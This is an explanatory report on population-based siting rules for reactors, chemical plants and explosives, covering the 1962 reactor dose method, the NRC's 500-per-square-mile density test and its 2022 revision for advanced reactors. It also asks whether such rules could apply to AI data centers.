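# Population-based siting rules for reactors, chemical plants and munitions, and whether they could be applied to AI data centers

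## What a siting rule does and the terms it uses

A siting rule is a legal or administrative requirement on where a hazardous facility may be located relative to people. Governments apply such rules to nuclear reactors, to chemical plants with large stocks of toxic or flammable material, and to factories and depots that hold explosives. Most of these facilities run for decades without hurting anyone off site, but very rarely one fails in a way that can kill people far away.

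A government can reduce that danger by making the plant safer, with stronger tanks, containment buildings, sprays and filters, or by putting it where few people live. Safety engineering protects everyone, including workers on site, but mainly against failures its designers anticipated. Distance protects people whatever the cause of the accident, but it requires more land, roads and power lines and makes commutes longer. The protection lasts only as long as nobody builds houses on the empty land.

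Regulators usually want both distance and safeguards. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, calls land-use planning essential in its guiding principles on chemical accidents, but warns that it does not replace other ways of preventing a release. A regulator can still accept less of one in exchange for more of the other. The Atomic Energy Commission's *AEC Issues Reactor Site Criteria Guides for Public Comment* (1961), a notice from the agency that then licensed American reactors, allowed good safeguards to make up for a site with poor physical features. It also called for reactors of new, unproven design to be built in more isolated places, because nobody could yet be sure how they would behave.

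Large AI data centers are sites of tens of megawatts or more that mainly train or run AI models. They have entered the discussion partly because data centers have come under military attack. Iranian drones struck Amazon facilities in the Gulf in March 2026, and Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers of the Russian company Yandex that October, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal for deterrence between states, would place AI infrastructure far from cities. Neighbors also object to data centers. Marketplace's *Alabama residents weigh fighting or fleeing new data center* (2026) reports that in November 2026 voters in dozens of American localities decided whether to ban or limit them, and most results went against the industry.

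### The five parts of a siting rule

A siting rule consists of a reference event, a harm threshold, a distance, a count of people and a means of enforcement. The 1961 draft guides for reactors contain all five.

The reference event is the accident or attack that regulators assume, but do not predict, when they set the distance. The Atomic Energy Commission told applicants to suppose that a stated share of the radioactive material in the core had escaped into the reactor building, and it did not require them to explain how. A larger release means a longer distance, and no calculation can settle how bad an accident to assume. The Commission wanted no serious injury to anyone off site after an accident that was "unlikely, but still credible". For accidents beyond the credible, it hoped only that the number of deaths would not be catastrophic, so the required distance depends on which accidents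 are considered credible.

The harm threshold is the amount of harm that regulators will accept at the edge of the protected zone if the reference event occurs. It is rarely zero. For reactors the threshold is a dose of radiation, for explosives it is usually a blast pressure, and for toxic chemicals it may be an exposure that would kill a given percentage of the people who breathed the chemical.

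Once regulators have chosen an event and a threshold, they can calculate the required distance. A toxic cloud thins out as it travels, and a blast wave weakens as it spreads. If H(d) is the harm at distance d and T is the threshold, the required distance is the shortest one beyond which H(d) stays at or below T. Several thresholds produce several rings. A reactor, for example, has an exclusion area, where the operator controls all activities and can remove people, and outside it a low population zone, where few enough people live that the authorities could evacuate or otherwise protect them.

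The number of people counted near a site depends on the area used for the count. Lowndes County, Alabama, where a developer wants to build a very large data center, has about 13 people per square mile. At that density, about 40 people would live within a mile of the site. But according to Marketplace's *Wary of data center health impacts, some rural Alabamians are fighting back* (2026), the site is in the county's most densely populated census tract and less than a hundred yards from one resident's home, and hundreds of people would live next door. A rule based on the county average would approve this site as remote. The Atomic Energy Commission avoided setting a fixed number for its low population zone because how many people can get out in time depends on the roads, the planning and exactly where the residents live.

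Enforcement covers both the operator, who must respect the distance when building, and everyone else, who must respect it afterwards. A regulator can refuse a license, require the operator to control the land, or give advice. In Britain, planning authorities must consult the national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), about certain developments near major hazard sites, as *HSE's land use planning methodology* sets out. The OECD warns about piecemeal development, in which many small approvals, each harmless enough on its own, together raise the overall risk. Where no such powers exist, residents depend on developers' promises. Lowndes County has no zoning laws and hence no noise limits, so only the developer's promise holds the data center to 55 decibels or less.

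### Dose and overpressure

Harm thresholds often use the rem, a unit of radiation dose weighted for its effect on the body. One rem equals 10 millisieverts. The average person in the United States receives about 0.62 rem a year from all sources, including natural and medical ones, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Dose (radiation)*. The threshold in the 1961 guides was 25 rem to the whole body, or roughly forty years of that exposure. A person at the edge of the exclusion area could have received that dose within two hours of the release.

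Overpressure is the pressure of a blast wave above normal atmospheric pressure, and American sources give it in pounds per square inch (psi). A sonic boom can break glass at 0.04 psi, according to *Overpressure Levels of Concern*, which NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, wrote for users of ALOHA, a program that models chemical releases. Even a low overpressure can exert a large force on a wall because it acts on every square inch. On a wall eight feet high and twelve feet long, 1 psi exerts nearly 14,000 pounds of force for an instant.

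By default, ALOHA marks three blast pressures: 1.0 psi, which shatters glass; 3.5 psi, at which serious injury is likely; and 8.0 psi, which destroys buildings. NOAA says blast has no well-defined standard like the one for toxic exposure, so it chose these values after reviewing several sources. In NOAA's damage table, glass typically fails at 0.15 psi, and houses are partly demolished and uninhabitable at 1.0 psi. A zone that ends at 1.0 psi therefore leaves out a wide ring where windows still break. It also leaves out flying fragments, which can travel well past the pressure zone and which ALOHA does not model.

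Blast thresholds for people are largely thresholds for building damage. In NOAA's table, the direct effect of pressure begins to kill people at about 14.5 psi, whereas houses are almost completely destroyed at 5 to 7 psi. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, likewise reports that blast kills mostly indirectly, when walls fall on people or glass and debris hit them.

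### Consequence-based and risk-based rules

A consequence-based rule bases the distance on the effects of a reference event, whatever its probability. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* describes the usual procedure. The analyst calculates how far from the plant the exposure in a reference scenario drops to a chosen level, such as the one that would kill one per cent of people, and draws a circle with that radius. The zone is a circle because the wind might carry a cloud in any direction.

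Under a risk-based rule, the distance depends on the yearly chance that the facility seriously harms a person at a given spot. The analyst lists the possible accidents and estimates how often each would occur and how likely it would be to seriously harm a person at that spot. The analyst then multiplies the two estimates for each accident and adds up the results. Joining the spots with equal totals gives a contour on the map, which can bulge in the direction of the prevailing wind.

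The OECD also describes a generic approach, in which authorities fix a safety distance for each type of activity without analyzing each site in detail. This is quick and easy to check, but it gives well-run and badly run plants of the same type the same distance.

The choice between consequence-based and risk-based rules depends on how far one trusts estimates of rare events. Suppose a regulator allows a yearly risk of death of up to 1 in a million at the nearest house, and two plants have identical tanks. Plant A's tank has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting each year. Plant B has better steel and more inspections, and its engineers estimate the chance at 1 in a million. A consequence-based rule requires the same distance for both plants, because a burst would do the same damage at either. Under the risk-based rule, the nearest house to plant A must be far enough away that a burst would give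 a resident no more than a 1 in 100 chance of dying. Plant B needs no distance, because even if a burst were certain to kill the people next door, their yearly risk would only just reach the limit.

Supporters of risk-based rules can fairly say that plant B deserves its advantage, and that a rule which ignores prevention gives operators less reason to pay for it. But nobody can check an annual chance of one in a million by watching the plant, since even a thousand such plants would together average only one burst every thousand years. If the true chance is a hundred times higher, the families along the fence bear a hundred times the permitted risk, and the plant's ordinary operation would not reveal it.

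Some regulators respond by supplying the figures. In March 2026 the Irish regulator, the Health and Safety Authority, put its *Guidance on technical land-use planning advice* (2026) out for consultation. The guidance sets out accident frequencies and modelling parameters for all sectors under the Seveso III Directive, the European Union's law on major accidents with dangerous substances. The British regulator likewise publishes failure rates for use in risk assessments. Standardization stops operators from choosing favorable figures, but the standard figures can still be uncertain.

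A consequence-based rule doesn't require a numerical estimate of probability, which makes it attractive for a new technology with no accident record, or for a deliberate attack, whose likelihood depends on what an enemy decides. But a regulator who ignored probability entirely would have to plan for the worst accident imaginable, and few sites would pass. The regulator therefore plans for a credible event, and deciding which events are credible takes a rough judgment about how likely they are.

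### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the yearly chance that the facility kills or seriously harms one person at a given place. According to a paper from the pipeline operators' association UKOPA (2025), British land-use planning defines it as the probability of receiving a "dangerous dose" or worse, whereas many other regulators count only deaths. A risk of one in a million may therefore mean different things in different countries.

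Societal risk is the chance of events that harm many people at once. Unlike the risk to each individual, it depends on how many people live nearby. For example, a hypothetical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of releasing a toxic cloud. All its neighbors live in a ring at the same distance from the plant. The wind is equally likely to blow in any direction, and the cloud covers one tenth of the ring and kills everyone there. Each neighbor's yearly risk of being killed is therefore 1 in 10,000 times one tenth, or 1 in 100,000, whether the ring contains 50 people or 50,000.

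| Neighbors | Yearly risk to each | Deaths in one accident | Yearly chance of that many deaths | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, spread evenly around the ring | 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0005 |
| 50,000, spread evenly around the ring | 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 |
| 50,000, all within one tenth of the ring | 1 in 100,000 | 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 |

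Many authorities consider both individual and societal risk, because a limit on individual risk alone would treat a village and a city alike, while a limit on societal risk alone could leave the few people in a farmhouse by the site fence in great danger.

The bottom row shows that the average number of deaths, which analysts call potential loss of life, is also an incomplete measure of risk. Crowding all 50,000 people on one side leaves the individual risk and the average unchanged, but the worst accident now kills ten times as many people. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency (2009) therefore treats potential loss of life as a separate measure from societal risk, which analysts commonly plot as a curve showing how often accidents kill at least a given number of people.

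Whether one accident with 5,000 deaths is worse than 5,000 accidents with one death each is a moral question that a curve can't settle. On one view, every death counts the same, so a regulator who spends extra to prevent large disasters will save fewer lives overall. On another, a disaster is worse because it can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a town as a community, while the same number of scattered deaths would not. Regulators have mostly taken the second view and require the largest accidents to be the rarest.

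In 1961, the Atomic Energy Commission listed avoiding serious injury to individuals and avoiding a catastrophic number of deaths as separate objectives. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, proposed a rule in July 2026 titled *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The rule would keep the long-standing preference for thinly populated sites, but it would also allow reactors in more crowded places if an assessment comparing the societal risks with the societal benefits justified it.

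## How a reactor's exclusion area and low population zone are calculated

American regulators find the distances around a reactor by assuming that its core has melted and that radioactive material is leaking slowly out of the reactor building, then calculating the dose to somebody standing downwind. The method dates from the Atomic Energy Commission's *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962), which became Part 100 of the federal regulations on energy.

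The Commission had first published general criteria in May 1959, and most commenters opposed any regulation. They thought it would set arbitrary limits, and that nobody had enough experimental data to justify specific ones. According to a later account from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), some people inside the Commission also worried that it was too early in the industry's life to write such criteria into law.

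The draft guides that the Atomic Energy Commission issued in 1961 contained a sample calculation with a value for every quantity. Many commenters objected that fixed numbers would make the rule rigid, and that the sample put too much weight on isolation and gave engineers too little chance to replace it with better safeguards. The Commission took the numbers out of the rule, and its staff published them separately with the full method in *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962), better known as TID-14844.

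The rule therefore fixes the doses and exposure times, while the applicant has to choose and defend the assumed release from the core, the building's leak rate and the weather conditions. In practice, most of these assumptions came from TID-14844. Later federal guidance on reactor accidents relied on it, according to *Advanced Reactor Siting Policy Considerations* (Belles, Flanagan and colleagues, 2019), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. As of July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations section *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance* still let applicants use TID-14844 as a starting point.

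### The doses that define each distance

The exclusion area must be large enough that a person standing anywhere on its boundary for the first two hours of the release would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body and no more than 300 rem to the thyroid from radioactive iodine. The thyroid, a gland in the neck, collects iodine from the blood, so inhaling radioactive iodine can give it a very large dose while the rest of the body receives little. Whichever limit requires the longer distance sets the boundary.

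The low population zone uses the same two dose limits but a much longer exposure. A person who stays at its outer edge for the whole time the cloud takes to pass must receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid. In the staff's sample calculation, the release continues until the iodine in the building has decayed away, which takes weeks.

The population center distance runs from the reactor to the nearest edge of a densely populated center with more than about 25,000 residents. It must be at least one and one-third times the radius of the low population zone. Under the current text, city limits do not decide where the center begins, so dense suburbs outside them can count as part of it.

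The operator must control the exclusion area but doesn't have to keep it empty. A highway, railroad or river may cross it if the operator has arranged to control the traffic in an emergency. Residents are normally not allowed, and anyone who does live there must be easy to move out.

### From a melted core to a leaking building

The reference event for reactors was the "maximum credible accident", one whose consequences no other credible accident would exceed. For water-cooled reactors, the staff took this to be a complete break in a major cooling pipe. The water flashes into steam, the emergency cooling fails to keep up, and the fuel melts from the heat it still gives off after shutdown. DiNunno and colleagues called such a break extremely unlikely, and the fuel melts only if the emergency cooling also fails.

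The staff called the amount of radioactive material that would then get into the building "unpredictable". Earlier studies had often assumed about 10 per cent of everything in the core. Experiments suggested that this was too high for the usual accidents, but nobody knew by how much. In their sample calculation, the staff assumed that the building received all of the noble gases (unreactive gases such as xenon and krypton), half of the halogens (which include iodine) and 1 per cent of the solids. This came to about 15 per cent of the core's radioactivity. They also assumed that half of the released iodine would stick to walls and equipment, leaving a quarter of the core's iodine in the air of the building.

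The containment building holds almost all of this radioactive material. The staff assumed that 0.1 per cent of the building's air leaks out per day, at a constant rate. For the weather, they assumed a temperature inversion, in which warm air keeps the cooler air below it from mixing upward, and a wind of one meter per second, slower than walking pace. They estimated that air is this still 15 to 25 per cent of the time in most of the United States. They also assumed that the wind never changed direction, so the same person stayed in the middle of the cloud throughout.

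### A worked example for a 1,000-megawatt reactor

The staff rated reactors by thermal power, the heat that the core produces, which is about three times the electricity that the plant sells. For a reactor of 1,000 thermal megawatts, the thyroid dose at a given distance is a product of four quantities:

**dose = iodine released × dispersion factor × breathing rate × dose factor**

The iodine released is in curies, a unit of radioactivity. The dispersion factor converts it into the concentration that a person downwind breathes, added up over the time of exposure. It equals

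**1 ÷ (π × u × σy × σz)**

where u is the wind speed and σy and σz measure how far the cloud has spread sideways and upwards. With the staff's weather, both widths grow with distance d (in meters) raised to the power 0.75: σy is 0.283 × d^0.75 and σz is 0.0495 × d^0.75. At 1,000 meters the cloud has spread about 50 meters sideways but only 9 meters upwards, because the inversion keeps it low. The dispersion factor there is 1 ÷ (3.14 × 1 × 50.3 × 8.8), or about 0.00072 seconds per cubic meter.

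Most of the dose comes from iodine-131, which has a half-life of eight days. The core holds about 25 million curies of it, and a quarter of that, about 6.3 million, is in the building's air. In two hours the building leaks one twelve-thousandth of its air, releasing about 520 curies. Multiplying those curies by the dispersion factor and by 0.000347 cubic meters per second, the breathing rate of a person active during the day, gives the amount inhaled by somebody 1,000 meters away, about 0.00013 curies. Each curie inhaled gives the thyroid about 1.48 million rem, so this person's thyroid receives about 192 rem.

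Four other iodine isotopes add to the dose:

| Isotope | Curies leaked in two hours | Thyroid dose per curie inhaled (rem) | Dose at 1,000 meters (rem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine-131 | 520 | 1,480,000 | 192 |
| Iodine-132 | 595 | 53,500 | 8 |
| Iodine-133 | 1,150 | 400,000 | 115 |
| Iodine-134 | 680 | 25,000 | 4 |
| Iodine-135 | 965 | 124,000 | 30 |
| Total | | | 349 |

The total is above 300 rem, so the boundary has to be farther out. Since σy and σz each grow as d^0.75, the dose falls as 1/d^1.5 and drops to 300 rem at about 1,100 meters (0.69 mile). The staff's table gives 0.67 mile.

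The whole-body limit is easier to meet at this size. The whole-body dose comes mainly from gamma rays that travel straight from the material inside the building, and by 0.67 mile they are weak enough to meet the limit. For reactors below roughly 300 megawatts, the whole-body limit is the harder one to meet, so it sets the exclusion distance.

The calculation for the low population zone changes only the length of the release and the breathing rate, which is averaged over day and night. About 72,000 curies of iodine-131 escape over the whole accident, instead of 520. The thyroid dose falls to 300 rem at about 10 miles (10.3 in the staff's table). Adding a third to 10.3 miles puts the nearest edge of a population center at least 13.7 miles away, where the same formula gives a thyroid dose of about 195 rem.

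These figures also show how much the rule depends on evacuation. A person just outside the exclusion area would receive a thyroid dose of 300 rem in two hours, and more than 16,000 rem if they stayed for the whole release and the wind never shifted. Under the staff's assumptions, people living near the inner edge of the low population zone are therefore safe only if someone evacuates them or protects them in some other way. This is why the rule defines the zone by whether the authorities could protect its residents in time.

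Small changes in assumptions can noticeably move the boundary. The 1961 draft gave an exclusion distance of 0.53 mile for the same reactor, and its dose figures correspond to a person breathing at the 24-hour average rate. In 1962 the staff switched to the faster daytime rate for the two-hour exposure, which accounts for nearly all of the increase to 0.67 mile.

### How distance grows with power

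Doubling a reactor's power doubles the iodine in its core and, under the staff's assumptions, the amount that leaks out. Because the dose is inversely proportional to distance raised to the power 1.5, the required distance is proportional to reactor power raised to the two-thirds. Doubling the reactor's power therefore gives the low population zone a radius about 59 per cent larger and about two and a half times the area.

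| Thermal power (megawatts) | Exclusion distance (miles) | Low population zone (miles) | Population center distance (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 500 | 0.43 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 10.3 | 13.7 |
| 1,500 | 0.88 | 13.3 | 17.7 |

The staff's table stops at 1,500 thermal megawatts, but a plant that sells 1,000 megawatts of electricity needs a core of roughly 3,000 thermal megawatts. Extending the calculation to that size gives an exclusion distance of about 1.4 miles, a low population zone of about 21 miles and a population center distance of about 28 miles. The low population zone would cover nearly 1,400 square miles, and the authorities would need a workable plan to protect everyone in it. Few sites near the plant's customers could meet these requirements.

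Applicants could shorten the distance by changing the other numbers in the formula. If sprays and filters removed nine-tenths of the iodine, the 21-mile zone would shrink by a factor of about 4.6, to about 4.5 miles. A containment building that leaked a tenth as fast would have the same effect. DiNunno and colleagues left sprays and filters out of their sample calculation, although they thought such equipment could cut the iodine by a factor of 10 to 1,000. The rule let applicants argue that their own designs would achieve such reductions.

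Putting several reactors on one site can also lengthen the distances. If an accident in one reactor could not set off an accident in another, the applicant calculates the distances for each reactor separately and overlays the resulting zones. If the reactors are connected so that an accident could spread, the applicant must assume that they all release their material at once, unless the regulator accepts a reason for assuming less. Two connected 1,000-megawatt reactors would then need the same distances as a single 2,000-megawatt reactor.

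### How cautious the calculation is

DiNunno and colleagues thought that their method overstated the distances, and they estimated the effect of each assumption. The pressure in the building would drop as the steam condensed, so assuming a constant leak might make the doses 5 to 10 times too high. Over a leak lasting days, shifts in the wind could reduce the dose by a factor of 2 to 50. The weather that prevails about three-quarters of the time could dilute the cloud 5 to 1,000 times more than the assumed inversion. If these effects are independent, the lowest estimates combined would cut the dose at the edge of the low population zone by a factor of 50, from 300 rem to 6.

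Later guidance dropped some of this caution. Belles and colleagues describe federal guides that let applicants assume the leak rate halves after the first 24 hours. Most of the iodine-131 in the sample calculation escapes after the first day, so this change alone would shorten the radius of the low population zone by about a third.

All of these margins depend on the containment building staying intact. The staff assumed that the pipe breaks, the cooling fails and the fuel melts, but that the building still leaks only a thousandth of its air each day. They said that if the building failed at the outset, the consequences would be "many orders of magnitude" worse. They also noted that the total release into the building could be up to six times larger than they assumed, and the release of long-lived material up to 99 times larger.

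Belles and colleagues also describe a 1982 reactor siting study by Sandia National Laboratories, whose analysts assumed that a severe accident would release 45 per cent of the core's iodine-131. In the 1962 sample, only about 0.3 per cent escapes the building. The analysts concluded that an exclusion area of 1 to 2 miles could prevent many early deaths and injuries in smaller accidents, but would do little in very large ones unless it was also very large. The models of that period probably overestimated releases, but the study still suggests that the exclusion area mainly protects people in accidents where the containment at least partly holds.

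The Atomic Energy Commission set the population center distance partly because it knew that accidents worse than the reference event were possible, and that evacuation or shelter might not be feasible in a large city. It also wanted to limit the total dose to the population, the sum of everyone's individual doses, but found no single formula that achieved both aims. The Commission chose the factor of one and one-third because a distance of that kind came close to meeting both for several projects it had evaluated. It warned that a greater distance might be necessary for very large cities but did not say how much greater. According to a later NRC history, Part 100 gave no other effective guidance on sites near big cities, and in 1975 the staff added numerical limits on population density.

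### What the 25 rem figure means

The 1962 rule allowed a calculated dose of 25 rem at the boundary. In a footnote, the Commission called this figure and the 300 rem figure "reference values" for judging sites and said that they were not acceptable limits for emergency doses to the public. As of July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations still used both figures for older power reactors and for test reactors.

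The 25 rem figure came from radiation protection for workers. The NCRP, a national advisory body, had recommended that a worker who received that dose once in a lifetime, in an accident or emergency, could disregard it when adding up their exposure record. In 1961 the Commission admitted that the NCRP had published no comparable recommendation for the thyroid, and said only that it believed its figure of 300 rem was conservative.

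Nobody claims that the doses are acceptable. The numbers are justified partly by the requirement that the accident be extremely improbable. DiNunno and colleagues wrote that the doses could not be considered separately from the likelihood of a serious accident or the number of people exposed. A reactor expected to melt down every few decades would be unacceptable even if its neighbors would receive only 24 rem.

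The staff also wanted a method whose results roughly matched the sites that the Commission was already approving, and they checked it against 15 reactors that companies and agencies had proposed or already had permission to build. For the 630-megawatt Dresden reactor, the calculated and actual exclusion distances were both 0.50 mile. Ten reactors had longer exclusion distances than the method required and four had shorter ones, including Consolidated Edison's 585-megawatt reactor, with 0.30 mile against a calculated 0.48. Only two were closer to a population center than the method would allow, and one was 135 miles from the nearest center when about 5 would have been enough.

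This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the staff presented the method as one that reproduced existing practice. It shows that the rule would not have changed many earlier decisions, but not that those decisions were safe. A fixed method still lets a regulator compare a new site or design with those already approved, and it lets outsiders check the arithmetic.

In March 1979, a stuck valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania let cooling water escape, the operators misread their instruments, and part of the reactor's core melted. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, a person at the site boundary would have received less than 0.1 rem above the natural background, which is less than 1/250 of the 25 rem reference value. The roughly 2 million people around the plant received an average of about 0.001 rem, less than from a chest X-ray.

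The result fits the staff's belief that actual doses would be far below the calculated ones as long as the containment held. But it comes from a single accident with very small off-site releases, and it provides little evidence about accidents in which the containment fails.

### The rule for newer reactors

Power reactor applications since January 10, 1997 come under separate criteria, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Non-seismic siting criteria*. As of July 2026, these still required an exclusion area, a low population zone and a population center distance of at least one and one-third times the zone's radius. A single limit of 25 rem total effective dose replaces the separate limits for the whole body and the thyroid. It combines radiation from outside the body with the dose from material a person takes in. The limit still applies to a two-hour exposure at the exclusion area boundary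 and to exposure during the cloud's entire passage at the outer edge of the low population zone. Applicants must also evaluate how the air at their own site disperses a release.

In July 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a rule that would divide new power reactors into two tiers. Tier 1 reactors would follow a revised version of the less prescriptive part of the regulations, which contains the 1962 criteria and now covers test reactors and older power plants. All other new power reactors would be in Tier 2 and follow a revised version of the 1997 criteria. The conditions for Tier 1 are in draft guidance that accompanies the proposal.

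## How regulators limit the number of people living near a reactor

The dose limits for the exclusion area and the low population zone apply to a hypothetical person at the boundary, so they don't depend on how many people live beyond it. The population center distance takes population into account, but only by whether a densely populated center has more than about 25,000 residents. A city of 30,000 and a city of 3 million can therefore be equally close to the reactor, and separate towns of 20,000 can be closer.

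Better engineering widens this gap, because tighter containment and better filters lower the calculated doses and so shrink all three distances. When the NRC revised its siting regulations in 1996, it expected the next generation of reactors to meet the dose limits at a quarter of a mile or less, according to a passage reprinted in its staff's *Options and Recommendation for Population-Related Siting Considerations for Advanced Reactors*. With a low population zone of that radius, a large city could begin a third of a mile from the reactor.

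If the containment fails, the release can harm people much farther away, and the toll depends on how many people live downwind. Under NRC regulations, new reactors should therefore also be kept away from "very densely populated centers", and thinly populated areas are generally preferred. The regulations give no population figure for either, but the agency's staff give one in guidance.

### Five hundred people per square mile

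The number comes from the NRC's Regulatory Guide 4.7, *General Site Suitability Criteria for Nuclear Power Stations* (current edition 2024). Regulatory guides describe methods that NRC staff will accept, but applicants may use another method if they can justify it.

Under the guide, the population density around a new site should preferably be no more than 500 people per square mile, averaged over any distance out to 20 miles. That is about one person for every 1.3 acres. The 2014 edition used the same density and the same 20 miles. The number of people allowed within r miles is

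**500 × π × r²**

which comes to about 1,600 people within 1 mile, 157,000 within 10 miles and 628,000 within 20 miles.

A site has to pass at every distance up to 20 miles, so empty land farther out does not make up for a big town close to the reactor. In effect, the test gives each city its own minimum distance. If a city of P people stands alone in empty country, and we treat it as a single point on the map, it can be no closer than

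**√(P ÷ 500π)** miles.

A city of 25,000 has to be at least 4 miles from the reactor, a city of 100,000 at least 8 miles, and a city of 400,000 at least 16 miles. The required distance doubles when the population quadruples. The one-and-one-third rule instead bases the distance on the size of the low population zone, regardless of the size of the city.

The test does not count people who live more than 20 miles away, so a site 19 miles from a city of 700,000 fails but one 21 miles away can pass. The result also does not depend on where people live inside each circle. On a straight coast, half the circle is water, so the land could hold 1,000 people per square mile and the site would still pass. All 628,000 people allowed within 20 miles could live in one city on one side of the plant, and a release would expose all of them if the wind blew toward the city.

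The count includes people who work near the site, live there for part of the year or visit for recreation, weighted by the share of their time they spend there. A resort where 12,000 people each spend one month every summer therefore adds 1,000 to the count. The count excludes people who are only passing through.

The density should stay within the limit when the NRC first approves the site and for about five years afterwards. Applicants also have to project the population for each decade of 40 years of operation, but the 500 figure applies only to the early years. The staff regard later growth as normal and expect operators to update their emergency plans for it. They don't consider growth alone a reason to refuse to renew a license or to restrict a running plant.

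The limit is also flexible from the start. The guide rules out sites "well in excess" of 500 people per square mile but doesn't define the phrase. If a site only somewhat exceeds that figure, the applicant has to look carefully at less crowded alternatives. The more crowded site can still be chosen if, for example, it is less prone to earthquakes, has better road or rail access, needs shorter power lines or does less damage to wetlands.

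### Why the NRC kept its preference for remote sites

The NRC staff describe the figures of 500 people and 20 miles as generally consistent with past practice, and say that they took account of severe accidents at large water-cooled reactors and of US geography. Neither number comes from a formula. Like the 1962 dose method, the density test is partly based on what regulators had already been approving.

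The main argument for the test is defense in depth, the principle of using several independent layers of protection so that safety never depends on just one. In 1979, an NRC task force on siting recommended site approval requirements that did not depend on the plant's design. It wanted limits on population density that allowed for accidents worse than those the plant was designed to withstand. A mistake in the design would then not reduce the protection provided by distance from the nearest city.

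By 1996 the Commission had estimated that a new reactor could meet its safety goals with an exclusion area as small as 0.1 mile, and that building one closer to a dense city than usual would pose "a very low risk to the populace". It still decided to keep reactors away from densely populated centers, citing defense in depth and the extra safety that distance would bring.

The low estimate came from analyses of the reactor designs, and an unnoticed flaw in those analyses could make it too low. Distance would reduce the number of casualties even then, so requiring it was compatible with the low estimate. The precaution also cost American utilities little at the time, because they had not ordered a new reactor for years.

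The Commission wrote its preference for thinly populated areas into the regulations but left the figure of 500 in the guide. A developer with a more crowded site therefore only had to persuade the staff that the site was acceptable, whereas a figure in the regulations would have meant seeking a formal exemption.

### Four options for smaller reactors

The precaution became more of a burden once developers began designing much smaller reactors and reactors cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt instead of water. They expected accidents in these designs to be rarer and releases to be smaller and slower, and they wanted to build in places where the guide made building difficult.

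Retiring coal plants already have power lines, but often have a town nearby. In an Oak Ridge report, Belles and colleagues warned that the 20-mile circle might needlessly rule out many of these sites. The guide also worked badly for isolated settlements that needed a small power source. A settlement of 2,000 people within a mile of a reactor would exceed the 1,600 allowed there, even if nobody else lived within a hundred miles, while a site with 600,000 people spread evenly over the 20-mile circle would pass.

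Doane (2020), then the NRC's executive director for operations, gave the commissioners who head the agency four options in *Population-Related Siting Considerations for Advanced Reactors*. All four dealt only with the density test and left the exclusion area, the low population zone and the 25,000-resident rule unchanged.

Option 1 was to leave the guide unchanged and judge unusual proposals one at a time. This would have cost the NRC nothing immediately, but developers would have had to choose designs and sites without knowing what the agency would accept.

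Option 2 would have scaled the test to the size of the reactor. The staff used a simple measure of societal risk that came from Belles and colleagues:

**societal risk = π × r² × D × population density**

Here r is the distance from the reactor, and D is the amount of radioactive material that could escape, as a fraction of the amount from a large reactor. For a large reactor, D is 1, r is 20 miles and the density is 500 people per square mile, so the societal risk is 628,000. For a reactor producing about 50 megawatts of electricity, D is about 0.05. The NRC staff assumed that the contaminated area would shrink in proportion to D, from 1,256 square miles to about 63, and added 25 per cent for uncertainty, which gave a circle with a radius of 5 miles. Allowing the same 628,000 people in this circle gave a limit of 8,000 people per square mile. The staff called the result equivalent to the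 large reactor's societal risk, although the formula gives a figure only a twentieth as large.

In practice, the separate rule on centers of more than 25,000 people would usually have applied first. The formula also has no term for the probability of an accident, so it can compare two reactors fairly only if their accidents are equally likely. Replacing one 1,000-megawatt reactor takes twenty 50-megawatt reactors, and if each had 628,000 neighbors, twenty times as many people would live near a reactor.

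Option 3 kept the limit of 500 people per square mile but replaced the fixed 20 miles with a distance calculated for each design. The applicant would find the distance at which a person could receive 1 rem in the month after an accident, then apply the density limit out to twice that distance. The average American receives about 1 rem from all sources in nineteen months. The staff considered the federal guidelines for relocating people after an accident, which start at 2 rem in the first year. They preferred 1 rem in a month partly because applicants would already be calculating 30-day doses for their licenses. They also thought a month-long dose would help limit the number of people who might have to move away for a long time.

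Under Option 4, the most ambitious, the staff would have developed a measure of societal risk for each combination of reactor and site, probably in dollars. It would have accounted for how often accidents might happen and for the resulting economic losses, lost land, displaced residents and decontamination costs. This would have taken a lot of staff time, and the NRC would also have had to decide what to compare the result with, possibly the risks from natural disasters and other energy sources.

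The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main trade association, favored Option 3, as did several developers and the Nuclear Industry Council, which opposed broader societal measures. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, thought Option 2 too simple because it considered only one factor, such as power. The group wanted Option 4 if the NRC changed the guidance at all. The agency's independent expert committee on reactor safety called Option 3 the most reasonable but asked for more detail and examples. Doane recommended Option 3.

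### The vote of July 2022

The Commission took more than two years to decide. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *NRC approved a new approach that allows siting advanced reactors*, the Commission approved the change by two votes to one, with Chairman Christopher Hanson and Commissioner David Wright in favor and Commissioner Jeff Baran against. NRC's *Commission Voting Records (CVR) for 2020 Commission Papers* dates the decision to July 13, 2022. Kristine Svinicki, the previous chairman, had voted for Option 3 in November 2020 but left the agency before the others decided.

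Supporters thought the density test should depend on the harm an accident at a particular reactor could cause. Svinicki wrote in *Population Related Siting Considerations for Advanced Reactors* that the new criterion would be directly related to the potential radiological consequences. A rule that requires the same 20 miles for a 5-megawatt reactor and a 1,000-megawatt one is hard to defend. Hanson pointed to the method the NRC had already endorsed for reactors not cooled by water, which includes guidance on assessing uncertainty and on whether a design has enough defense in depth.

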